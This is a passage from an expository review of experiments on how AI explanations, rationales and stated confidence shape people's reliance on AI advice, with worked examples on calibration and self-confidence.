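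Khanna and colleagues put the net benefit of explanations at 3.2 points, but this appears to leave out the losses. Weighting the gains and losses by how often each occurred gives a net benefit of about 1.9 points (0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6). With effects of this size, explanations raise average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 52% of the time.

The explanations also drew the students further towards GPT-4's mistakes, so the average gain doesn't show that they judged the advice better. Explanations with this effect are counterproductive if the person is there to catch the mistakes.

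### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for social entrepreneurs, and volunteers and staff screen the submissions before anyone evaluates them in depth. Lane and colleagues ran a field experiment on this first round of the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided whether each of 48 submissions was good enough to advance. The "experts" were people who worked for, sponsored or reviewed for MIT Solve, so they did not necessarily have deep knowledge of health equity.

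Lane and colleagues randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the submission, or that recommendation with a written rationale. They used the judgments of four human experts as the standard for a correct decision. A false pass is a submission that a screener passed but the experts would have failed, and a false rejection is one that a screener failed but the experts would have passed.

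According to the 2026 revision of the paper, GPT-4's recommendations alone improved the screeners' decisions, but recommendations with a rationale did not, even though screeners complied with them more. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the revision's explanation that the rationales suppressed "productive overrides" (cases where someone rightly rejects the AI's recommendation) by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

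According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the revision, screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation, with or without a rationale. Without AI, their decisions matched its recommendations 54% of the time. Most of the influence therefore came from the recommendation itself. The rationale mattered mainly when GPT-4 recommended rejection. It made screeners more likely to follow that recommendation, which reduced false passes but substantially increased false rejections.

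This can happen without any change in accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that the experts would advance 40 of 100 submissions. Unaided screeners wrongly pass 18 and wrongly reject 12, so they get 70 right. With a rationale, they wrongly pass 8 and wrongly reject 22, so they still get 70 right, but they pass only 18 good submissions instead of 28. This is a worse result in a first round, because a later round can still reject a weak submission but usually can't recover a good one that was rejected earlier.

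Lane and colleagues suggest that rejections were more persuasive because people weigh negative information more heavily than positive information. Rejecting a proposal also avoids committing money to it, and a ready-made argument makes the rejection easy to justify.

The study's emphasis has shifted between versions. The first version reported that screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission. The rationale made no significant difference for objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. For subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgment, screeners followed GPT-4 12 points more often when it gave a rationale. The pattern was the same for experts and community screeners. It also fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, since a screener can check a factual claim against the application but has no comparable way to check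 a verdict on originality.

The first version also used mouse tracking. When GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale. Reading the rationale closely may have helped them see its weak points. But screeners chose how much to click, and those who already doubted the recommendation may have looked harder for grounds to reject it.

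Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, analysed 3,002 decisions and found that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations. Screeners were drawn to persuasive rationales and to GPT-4 judgments that were consistent across criteria. They can notice both qualities without opening the application, and a rationale can have both and still be false.

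In the 2025 version, both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than no AI, but in the 2026 revision only the recommendation without a rationale did. The experiment was the same, so the claim that a rationale cancels the benefit of the recommendation seems to depend on the analysis. It deserves less confidence than the finding, common to both versions, that adding a rationale increased compliance but did not improve decisions. The experiment judged decisions against four experts' opinions of early-stage proposals, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded. Lane and colleagues' concern that rationales lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential is therefore still largely a suspicion.

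MIT Solve later used AI to screen applications. Its *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* (2026) reports that the tool halved screening time in 2025, when MIT Solve received more than 2,900 applications, and maintained the quality of evaluation. It also reports that novice reviewers benefited most and lists persuasive rationales as a remaining risk.

### Diagnosing skin disease

Diagnosis has right and wrong answers, unlike screening proposals, which is partly a matter of taste. In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published an experiment by Orson Xu, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues, in which primary care physicians and people without medical training diagnosed skin conditions from images. Some saw only an AI's diagnosis. Others also saw an explanation written by a language model, or example images of similar conditions.

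*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) reports that the written explanation had the largest effect on lay people's accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was right, the explanation improved their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the diagnosis alone or the example images did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the written explanation, compared with 14.6% with the diagnosis alone.

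If these are percentage-point changes from unaided accuracy, prose explanations from an AI make lay people more accurate on average only if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time (21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1)). Lay people often became more confident after reading an explanation, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

Some of the explanations were deliberately poor, and lay people often found them convincing anyway. Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they were more convinced by vague or generic explanations. That makes sense if they were looking for a mismatch between the text and the image. A remark that fits almost any mole is unlikely to conflict with the one on the screen, but it also doesn't help them judge whether the diagnosis is right.

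The physicians were much harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the AI's diagnosis alone and by 17.7% with the written explanation. This difference was not statistically significant, so although Zewe writes that clinicians did best without an explanation, it is safer to conclude that the explanation did not improve their accuracy.

The text did improve the physicians' calibration. This could matter in practice even if the number of correct diagnoses stays the same, because a doctor who knows which cases are doubtful can refer those patients to a dermatologist. The same kind of text made lay people surer of wrong answers. The physicians probably did better because they could compare the text with what they knew about skin disease. But medical training doesn't fully protect people, as the students in Khanna and colleagues' study show.

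### When rationales do no harm

Some experiments have found little or no harm from explanations. In an experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues, people who read a fluent explanation caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while people who saw only its estimate of how likely it was to be right caught 37.5%. The first version of their paper called this a "persuasion paradox". As SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts, they later toned down the claim. The revision, posted in August 2026, keeps both figures but reports that the differences between the four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), and concludes that no single kind works best for every task. The experiment doesn't establish that explanations do harm, but the gap is large and the p-value is close to the usual threshold, so it also gives little reason to think there is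 no harm.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations slightly improved decisions made with an AI that draws on more than one kind of data. The AI gave either a single combined recommendation or a separate one for each kind. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and by 3.8 points with separate advice. Across both, the odds of a correct decision were 16% higher with explanations. The reported p-value of 0.025 is for a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.049, which is barely significant.

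The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. But it found no measurable drop in how often people overruled wrong advice, whereas that rate fell at MIT Solve. In this experiment, at least, explanations seem to have been mildly useful and fairly safe.

An explanation can also change what people look at without changing what they decide. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of a prototype that suggests changes to nurses' shift plans. When the suggestions came with explanations, participants looked more at the explanations and less at the shift plan. They valued the explanations, and four linked them to greater trust or willingness to act on the advice. But participants accepted about as many suggestions as they did without explanations, and were about as confident in their decisions.

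The eye movements match the mechanism that Lane and colleagues propose, in which people read the rationale instead of checking the material. Participants' decisions didn't change, so this substitution doesn't always lead to more agreement. The design of the prototype may be part of the reason, since three participants never noticed the explanations and two found them too wordy to read properly.

### Rationales that carry information

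An explanation can help readers judge an answer only if it differs noticeably between right and wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) identifies two features that can help. In an experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers, but they relied less on wrong answers when the model's response included sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

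The formula above shows why spotting a contradiction in a rationale helps readers judge whether to rely on the AI's answer. Suppose again that an AI is right 75% of the time, and that readers can spot a contradiction in 30% of the rationales for wrong answers but only 5% of those for right ones. If a reader spots a contradiction, the odds that the AI is right fall from 3 to 3 × 0.05/0.30 = 0.5, a probability of 33%. If the reader doesn't, the odds rise to 3 × 0.95/0.70, or about 4.1, a probability of 80%.

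Contradictions help readers spot wrong answers only if wrong answers contain more of them than right ones. If a model writes consistently even when it is wrong, readers lose that warning. Consistency helped persuade the screeners at MIT Solve, but it would have been a good reason to agree with GPT-4 only if its bad recommendations had tended to be less consistent. Sources are more reliable for checking an answer, because readers can compare it with text the model did not write. However, sources are of little use if nobody opens them, and checking them takes effort.

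Another approach is to change when people see a rationale, or how many they see. Khanna and colleagues estimate that showing explanations selectively, for example only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold, would be worth 25–40% more than always showing them. If the AI is well calibrated, the persuasive text would then mostly accompany correct advice. They calculated this estimate from their experiment and have not tested the policy with people.

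Lane and colleagues propose testing a display that gives reasons for and against accepting a submission. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) recommend not showing people the AI's rationales while they screen ideas, and suggest having the AI make the strongest case for an idea before anyone scores it. Such a case might offset the tendency to reject ideas, but if the AI can argue equally well for every idea, its arguments won't help people choose between them.

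An explanation can also reveal a fact that the recommendation alone does not show. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and saw an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. A text written to support the recommendation would be unlikely to give them this reason to disagree.

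People are not good at predicting which explanations will help them. In a second experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations that complemented what they privately knew and that made their decisions more accurate. Before seeing persuasive advice, the students in Khanna and colleagues' study underestimated by 23% how much an explained recommendation would sway them, and they overestimated how critically they would read it.

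## How self-confidence decides whether people take advice

In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's advice and explanations had large effects, both good and bad, on medical students who were unsure of their diagnosis, and almost none on confident students. This pattern fits a simple rule that people who disagree with an adviser lean towards whichever they have more confidence in, themselves or the adviser. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers give a version of this rule for AI, that people are more likely to adopt an AI's answer when the AI shows high confidence and they have little confidence in themselves.

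The rule works well if both levels of confidence are accurate. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on a yes/no question, having used separate evidence, and both answers were equally likely at the start. With p for the person's confidence and m for the AI's, the odds that the person is right are

p / (1 − p) × (1 − m) / m

If the person is 60% sure and the AI disagrees with 75% confidence, the odds that the person is right are 1.5 × 0.33 = 0.5, or a probability of 33%. These odds are above 1 exactly when the person is more confident than the AI, so whichever of them is more confident is more likely to be right.

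### Plant operators and chess players

Engineers studied how people weigh trust in automation against confidence in themselves long before people took advice from language models. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) ran four experiments in which operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant chose how much to rely on three automatic controllers and how much to control the plant by hand. The operators repeatedly rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their ability to control the plant manually.

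A statistical model that combined the two ratings with a bias for each operator accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much the operators used the three controllers. The biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation, so two people with the same ratings could still make different choices. A fault affected trust over several trials, not just the one in which it happened.

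Neville Moray supervised this work, and he and Lee published a further paper in 1994. It found that reliance on automation was strongly related to the difference between operators' trust in it and their self-confidence, according to *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022). But the operators were choosing whether to do a job themselves or leave it to the automation, not whether to accept an answer.

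Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, used chess puzzles to study advice-taking directly. In their experiment, 100 people solved 30 puzzles each. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned whether it was good. Then they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. For some participants, the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% during the experiment, and for the rest it rose from 20% to 80%. The researchers published the data in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022).

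Chong and colleagues concluded that people's self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, guided their decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. They also found that people often blamed themselves for bad results and fell into a "vicious cycle" of relying on a poorly performing AI.

Bad advice could make people more dependent on the adviser by lowering their confidence in their own judgment. Suppose a player gives up a good move for a bad suggestion. In this procedure, the feedback shows that the final move was bad, but not that the original move was good. The player may conclude that they are bad at chess, trust themselves less on the next puzzle and accept another bad suggestion.

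People's view of the adviser sometimes matters too. Lee needed both ratings to explain the operators' choices. In experiments with more than 1,100 online workers, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and Gerstenberg found that beliefs about how well humans and AI perform a task affected whether people heeded advice. Once people heeded it, they used suggestions from humans and AI in similar ways.

When an adviser states no confidence, people seem to estimate it themselves and compare it with their own. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants estimated how confident an AI was with no information about how it made decisions. In a further experiment, participants' use of advice from a person or an algorithm was consistent with such estimates. They reversed their answer in 29.5% of disagreements, more often when the task was hard or their first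 answer was wrong.

### When the comparison misleads

If people misjudge how likely they are to be right, the same rule leads them to the wrong choice. The table gives two invented examples, each with a well-calibrated AI.

| | Overconfident person | Underconfident person |
|---|---|---|
| How sure the person is | 70% | 60% |
| How often the person is right | 55% | 80% |
| How sure the AI is, and how often it is right | 65% | 70% |
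| What the person does | Overrides the AI | Yields to the AI |
| Resulting accuracy | 55% | 70% |
| Accuracy with the opposite choice | 65% | 80% |

Both people lose 10 percentage points of accuracy, all in cases where their own answer differs from the AI's. If the overconfident person and the AI make their mistakes independently, then in 100 yes/no cases only the AI is right in about 29 and only the person is right in about 19. By always overriding the AI, the person gets about 10 fewer cases right than they would by always following it.

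Miscalibrated self-confidence doesn't always lead to worse decisions. The overconfident person in the table would be right to follow an AI that was 80% confident and 80% accurate, and right to override one that was 52% confident and 52% accurate. They choose wrongly only when the AI's accuracy is between their own accuracy (55%) and their confidence (70%), because they then override an AI that is more accurate than they are. This lowers their accuracy by at most 15 percentage points, the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. For the underconfident person, the most it can be lowered is 20 points.

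People can make the comparison well when they know how good they are at the task. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as cats, chairs and trucks. For 192 of the photographs, they could see an AI's classification, with darker shades of green showing higher confidence.

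People with this help came close to the theoretical maximum accuracy, which counted a photograph as correct if either the person or the AI would have classified it correctly. They did better with the AI than without it, even when the AI was less accurate than they were. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three reasons: people are experts at recognising everyday objects, they had to stop and state their confidence, and they saw the right answer after every photograph.

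The last of these matters a great deal in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, an experiment in which people saw pairs of texts and said which one a human had written. Some learned after each pair whether they were right. Average confidence was almost the same with and without this feedback (4.2 and 4.3 on a seven-point scale), but with feedback, people who felt confident were more often right. Without it, people made the most errors when they were most certain, and did worse than chance. The participants had no AI adviser, but anyone whose confidence was misplaced in this way and who followed the comparison rule would refuse help when they were most likely to be wrong.

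The confidence an AI displays can be misleading too. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues gave 135 people advice from one of three AIs, with or without the AI's confidence in that advice. Showing the most accurate AI's confidence raised the odds of a correct final decision by 14%, while showing the least accurate AI's confidence lowered them by 23% and made people switch to another answer more often. The least accurate AI was also the worst calibrated, so the experiment can't separate the effects of low accuracy and poor calibration.

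### How sure people are of a single answer

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* directly measures the link between confidence and reliance. Twenty-seven master's students solved RAVEN puzzles, in which a grid of shapes follows a hidden pattern and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options. They chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. They then saw an explanation and could revise their answer again.

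The analysis covers 206 trials in which the student's first answer differed from the AI's. Students who rated their confidence 1 adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who rated it 5. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75), so the most confident students had roughly a ninth of the odds of the least confident (0.58⁴ ≈ 0.11).

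This is strong evidence that the two are correlated, even in a small sample, but the researchers chose the analysis after the fact. The students also all came from scientific and technical fields, and the researchers did not assign their levels of confidence.

The experiment doesn't show whether explanations weaken or strengthen the relation between confidence and reliance, because the study reports no test comparing that relation with and without explanations. The reported test compares two kinds of explanation. Half of the procedure used rationales written by a language model, and the other half used heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the AI. The relation did not differ significantly between the two (odds ratio 0.94, p = 0.821), but the confidence interval, from 0.56 to 1.59, is wide enough to allow a considerable difference in either direction. Khanna and colleagues' results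 give some reason to expect such a difference.

Whether people change an answer can depend more on how confident they are in it than on whether it is right. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence*, confidence predicted switching almost three times as strongly as accuracy did. People changed their answer in about half of the trials when they felt unsure, but in only 16% of the trials when they were wrong.

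Differences in difficulty make all these results harder to interpret. A hard puzzle makes people less sure, but it may also make them more willing to take advice for other reasons, such as having run out of ideas. In the experiment on displaying confidence, people switched more often as the images became noisier. The RAVEN analysis removes part of this problem by adjusting for whether the student and the AI were right, but it reports no adjustment for the difficulty of each puzzle. It is therefore still unclear how much feeling surer about the same puzzle would change people's behaviour.

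### Confidence as a general trait

Someone can think highly of their ability and still doubt a particular answer. The comparison rule is about confidence in the particular answer, so general self-confidence should predict reliance less well.

Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan studied the general kind of self-confidence, using data from 100 mechanical engineering students who improved designs for trusses, the triangular frameworks that hold up roofs and bridges. Before the experiment and after each problem, the students rated how good they were at designing trusses. The AI they worked with was right 80% of the time for half of the students and 20% of the time for the other half.

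With the good AI, students' self-confidence was not significantly related to how often they accepted its suggestions over 20 problems, or to their final score. With the bad AI, more confident students accepted fewer suggestions at most points in the experiment, and from the sixth problem onwards they also scored higher. We would expect this even if their confidence was unfounded, because anyone who rejects every suggestion from an AI that is wrong 80% of the time will usually be right to do so. The students' actual skill was unrelated to their reliance on either AI (correlations of −0.03 and −0.04).

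Most of these students had good reason to accept help. Their average unaided score implies that they chose a good action in only about a third of the problems, far less often than the good AI did. The students who trusted it least were not noticeably better than the others at solving the problems alone.

An earlier analysis of the same experiment did find that students' self-confidence just before a decision predicted whether they accepted the suggestion. That fits the distinction between general and momentary confidence, but not perfectly, because the students always rated their skill at designing trusses rather than their confidence in the answer they had just given.

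Self-confidence also looks more useful than it is when the AI gives bad advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, reports that more self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong AI advice. This helps only if they don't reject right advice just as readily, because most AI systems that hospitals would consider buying are right more often than wrong.

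### People who overestimate themselves

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju asked whether people who overestimate themselves in this way miss out on good advice. In their study, 249 people answered two batches of six logic questions, each with four options, and could revise every answer after seeing an AI's advice. The AI was right on four questions in each batch. After each batch, participants guessed how many of their six final answers were right.

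In the first batch, 101 people guessed too high. The table compares them with everyone else.

| Average in the first batch | Guessed too low | Guessed correctly | Guessed too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Disagreements in which they switched to the AI's answer | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Helpful advice accepted | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Harmful advice resisted | 67% | 41% | 27% |

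People who overestimated themselves changed their answers less often and accepted less than half as much helpful advice as people who estimated their own scores correctly. They were no better at resisting harmful advice, so stubbornness alone doesn't explain this. The most accurate group underestimated themselves, so people who know their own score evidently don't always use advice well.

The comparison has a serious weakness, however, because He and colleagues measured overestimation as people's guess of their score minus their actual score, which the AI's advice had already affected. Suppose two people each guess that they got four questions right. One accepts the AI's good advice and scores five, while the other rejects it and scores three. The second person counts as overestimating themselves because they rejected the advice. The results could therefore show that rejecting good advice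 causes overestimation, and not the other way round.

A later study casts further doubt on the Dunning–Kruger interpretation. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that 246 people who solved logic problems with AI overestimated their scores by four points on average but did not show the usual Dunning–Kruger pattern. A second experiment with 452 people had the same result.

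He and colleagues also tried to correct people's view of their own ability. Between the two batches, half of the participants did a four-question tutorial. It showed them the right answers and explained why any incorrect choices they had made were wrong. The AI's advice was misleading on two of the four questions.

Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average error in guessing their score fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves, a change that was not significant. They also became better at accepting helpful advice and resisting harmful advice, but these improvements did not meet the study's strict threshold. Among those who had underestimated themselves, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%, and the share of harmful advice they resisted fell from 72% to 30%.

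He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial gave modest people too high an opinion of themselves, or made them less willing to rely on the AI by showing them its mistakes. But these people switched to the AI's answer in 47% of disagreements in the first batch and 48% in the second, which fits neither explanation well.

Luck is a simpler explanation. With only six questions, some people score unusually well by chance, which makes them more likely to have underestimated their score. Their luck is average on the next six questions, so their score falls with or without a tutorial. The reverse happens to people who scored badly. Both groups did move towards the overall average of 57%. Ruling out luck would require a comparison with people who made the same misjudgments but had no tutorial, and the before-and-after analysis included only people who took it. When He and colleagues compared the second-batch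 scores of everyone who had the tutorial with those of everyone who didn't, they found no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.122).

Half of the participants saw explanations that highlighted the passages that most influenced the AI. Again, these had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy for people who overestimated themselves.

Research on advice from humans gives some support to the broader idea that weak performers lose by clinging to their own answers. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025), tournament chess players evaluated positions from past games, then revised their evaluations after seeing those of a stronger or weaker player. Good advice could have narrowed the gap between strong and weak players but didn't, partly because weaker players lost more by sticking to their first evaluation.

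### Exercises that calibrate self-confidence

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, studied people's confidence in single answers, which is closer to what the comparison rule requires. In all three studies, participants saw eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

They measured miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They grouped each participant's answers by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. For example, if someone gets 8 of 10 answers right at 60% confidence and 7 of 10 right at 90%, both gaps are 20 points, so the error is 20 points. Comparing overall averages would miss this miscalibration, because the person's average confidence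 and accuracy are both 75%.

In the first study, 94 people made 20 predictions each with an AI's help. Those with a larger calibration error overrelied more on the AI (a correlation of 0.34) and also underrelied more (0.40). Ma and colleagues caution that these correlations don't prove that miscalibration was the cause. They counted every wrong final decision as either overreliance or underreliance, so people who were bad at the task would score high on both, and may well have been badly calibrated too.

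The second study tested three exercises on 241 people, without any AI advice:

| Exercise | What people did | Calibration | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Before rating their confidence, named facts that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason for being wrong | Better | Higher | More mentally demanding, and felt more complex |
| Bet | Staked up to 10 coins on each answer | No significant change | Higher | No worse to use, but needs a suitable reward |
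| Feedback | Made 20 extra predictions and learned after each one whether they were right and whether their confidence fitted | Better | Higher | No worse to use, but takes time and needs cases with known answers |

People in the feedback exercise also saw a chart that compared their confidence with their accuracy. People who did no exercise were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the "think the opposite" and feedback groups rated theirs.

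The betting exercise may have failed because of its payoffs. A correct answer won as many coins as a wrong one lost, so anyone who thought they were more likely right than wrong would gain the most on average by betting the maximum of 10 coins. At 55% confidence, for example, that bet earns an average of one coin (0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10). Someone trying to win the most coins would bet 10 whether they were 55% or 95% sure, so they had no need to work out how confident they were beyond that. The stakes were also low, since ten coins were worth only five cents.

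The feedback exercise was the only one Ma and colleagues tested with AI advice. In the third study, 57 people did the exercise and 60 did not, and everyone then made predictions with an AI that showed its confidence and was right 75% of the time. The exercise improved calibration, and the people who did it were more likely to side with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. They rejected correct advice less often than the others, but accepted wrong advice about as often. Their accuracy did not improve significantly in cases where they and the AI first disagreed.

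People who did the exercise ended up more accurate than people who didn't, and more accurate than the AI. But they were already right 78% of the time before they saw any advice, and the advice didn't raise this significantly. They had also practised on 20 more cases with known answers, so some of the benefit probably came from learning to predict incomes. The random assignment shows that the exercise helped, but because it improved both skill and calibration, we can't tell whether better-calibrated confidence contributed. A better test would change people's confidence without teaching them the task.

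The exercise also made some errors more common. People who had done it made fewer mistakes when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but more when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. Good calibration doesn't prevent such mismatches. In the 20 cases that Ma and colleagues chose for their first study, the AI was well calibrated, but it was wrong in one of the ten cases where it was confident, and right in six of the ten where it was unsure. A person who always sides with the more confident party will tend to accept that one error, and to reject any of the six correct answers when they are surer of a wrong answer of their own.

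## How a model's stated confidence changes a person's own

Choosing the answer of whoever is more confident, the person or the AI, helps only if their confidence levels carry separate information. Suppose someone gets 90% of the questions right in one half of a quiz and 60% in the other, while an AI gets 75% right in both halves and always states 75% confidence. If the person's confidence matches their accuracy, they keep their own answers in the first half and use the AI's in the second, and get (90 + 75)/2 = 82.5% right. If their confidence drifts to 75% on every question because they keep seeing that number, the two confidence levels are always equal and can't help them choose. They then get 75% right on average, the same as the person or the AI would alone.

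Psychologists have found that when people make decisions together, their confidence levels become more similar. They call this confidence alignment. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also happens when the partner is an AI.

### Drifting towards the AI's confidence

In the experiment, 270 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, the same task that Ma and colleagues used. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone, and rated their confidence in each from 51% to 100%. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%. People's own predictions were right about 64% of the time.

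During the middle stage, participants gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's. So any change in their confidence came from what they had seen in earlier cases, not from anchoring on the AI's confidence in the current one.

Li and colleagues measured the gap between each person's average confidence and 80.4%. The gap shrank when people worked with the AI (d = 0.42, where d is the difference in standard deviations) and was still smaller than at the start when they worked alone again (d = 0.30). It made no significant difference whether people took advice from the AI, had a rule pick the more confident party's answer, or just watched the AI decide.

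Half of the participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and their confidence changed less than the others'. Without this feedback, the effects were 0.53 with the AI and 0.41 afterwards. With it, they were 0.32 and 0.18, and the effect afterwards was no longer significant. This may be because people who see that they get a third of the cases wrong have a reason not to feel 80% sure.

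An important gap in the experiment is that everyone saw an AI with the same average confidence, and nobody made all 120 predictions without an AI. Most people started out less confident than the AI, so if practice made them surer, they would also have moved towards 80%. Li and colleagues reply that some people who started above the AI's level became less confident. But some people's confidence would fall by chance anyway, especially if it was unusually high at first. A stronger test would randomly assign people to AIs with different levels of confidence and measure whether their own confidence moved towards the AI's.

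The drift was also only partial, and a partial drift can be harmless. In the quiz example, if the person's confidence moves halfway towards the AI's, from 90% to 82.5% and from 60% to 67.5%, they still make the right choice in both halves. Partial drift does harm when the AI's confidence varies. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time and feels 60% sure, but their confidence drifts to 70% after working with an AI that is usually 80% confident. If the AI then gives a different answer with 65% confidence, they should accept it, but they now feel surer than the AI and keep their own answer.

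### Who becomes better or worse calibrated

If people's confidence changes and their accuracy doesn't, their calibration changes too. Whether it improves depends on where they start:

| Person's confidence | People in the middle stage | Effect of moving towards the AI's 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Above their accuracy and above the AI's confidence | 25 | Better calibration |
| Above their accuracy but below the AI's confidence | 201 | Worse |
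| Below their accuracy but above the AI's confidence | 0 | Worse |
| Below their accuracy and below the AI's confidence | 44 | Better at first, then worse if it goes too far |

About three-quarters of the participants were in the second group. Someone who is right 64% of the time but feels 72% sure is overconfident by 8 points, and becoming 78% sure widens the gap to 14. People in this group whose confidence was closer to the AI's tended to have larger calibration errors (a correlation of −0.80 between error and distance from the AI, with accuracy held constant). But this is largely arithmetic, since anything else that raised their confidence would also have increased their error.

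The link between confidence and accuracy also disappeared. At first, more confident people were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17). The correlation was 0.06 with the AI and 0.03 afterwards, neither of them significant. These correlations compare different people, so they don't show whether each person still felt surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. People need that difference in confidence to decide when to take advice.

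When people took the AI's advice, their confidence ratings for the final answer were on average 3.0 points from the AI's, compared with 7.9 points for their first answer. This alignment can be sensible, because someone who adopts an answer from a well-calibrated AI should be about as sure of it as the AI's stated confidence. But it would be a mistake for them to carry that confidence over to answers they work out alone.

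### When the stated confidence is wrong

The AI's confidence in that experiment was roughly accurate. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), studied what happens when an AI's confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five options each. After choosing an answer, people saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their own. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, whereas people in a pilot test had solved about 26%.

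The confidence label was helpful on eight of the 20 puzzles, showing high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. It was misleading on seven, where it showed the reverse, and showed medium confidence on the other five. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was helpful. When the label was misleading, the gain was 2 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

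Fregosi and colleagues call these two sets "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but even a well-calibrated system is sometimes confident and wrong, and no real system could give every wrong answer a low confidence label. The experiment compares a nearly perfect warning signal with a misleading one, so the 18-point difference is much larger than better calibration could be expected to produce in practice. The two sets also used different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

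The misleading confidence labels did harm in two ways. When the AI was wrong, a high label made people more likely to give up a right answer of their own. The odds of giving it up relative to keeping it were 0.46 with a high label and 0.14 with a low one. When the AI was right and people were wrong, a low label led them to refuse most of the correct advice. The odds of refusing it relative to accepting it were 6.0 with a low label and about 0.5 with a high one.

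Participants rated advice with helpful labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed the mismatch when labels were unhelpful. This difference is small, though. Stated confidence had a much larger effect on the ratings (2.48 for high confidence, 1.87 for low), so people seem to have cared more about whether the advice sounded certain than whether that certainty was accurate.

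### Why a warning is not enough

A more realistic error is for an AI's confidence to be somewhat too high or too low throughout. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this by having people identify whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI 70%. Its confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group, and varied by up to 15 points from one photograph to the next.

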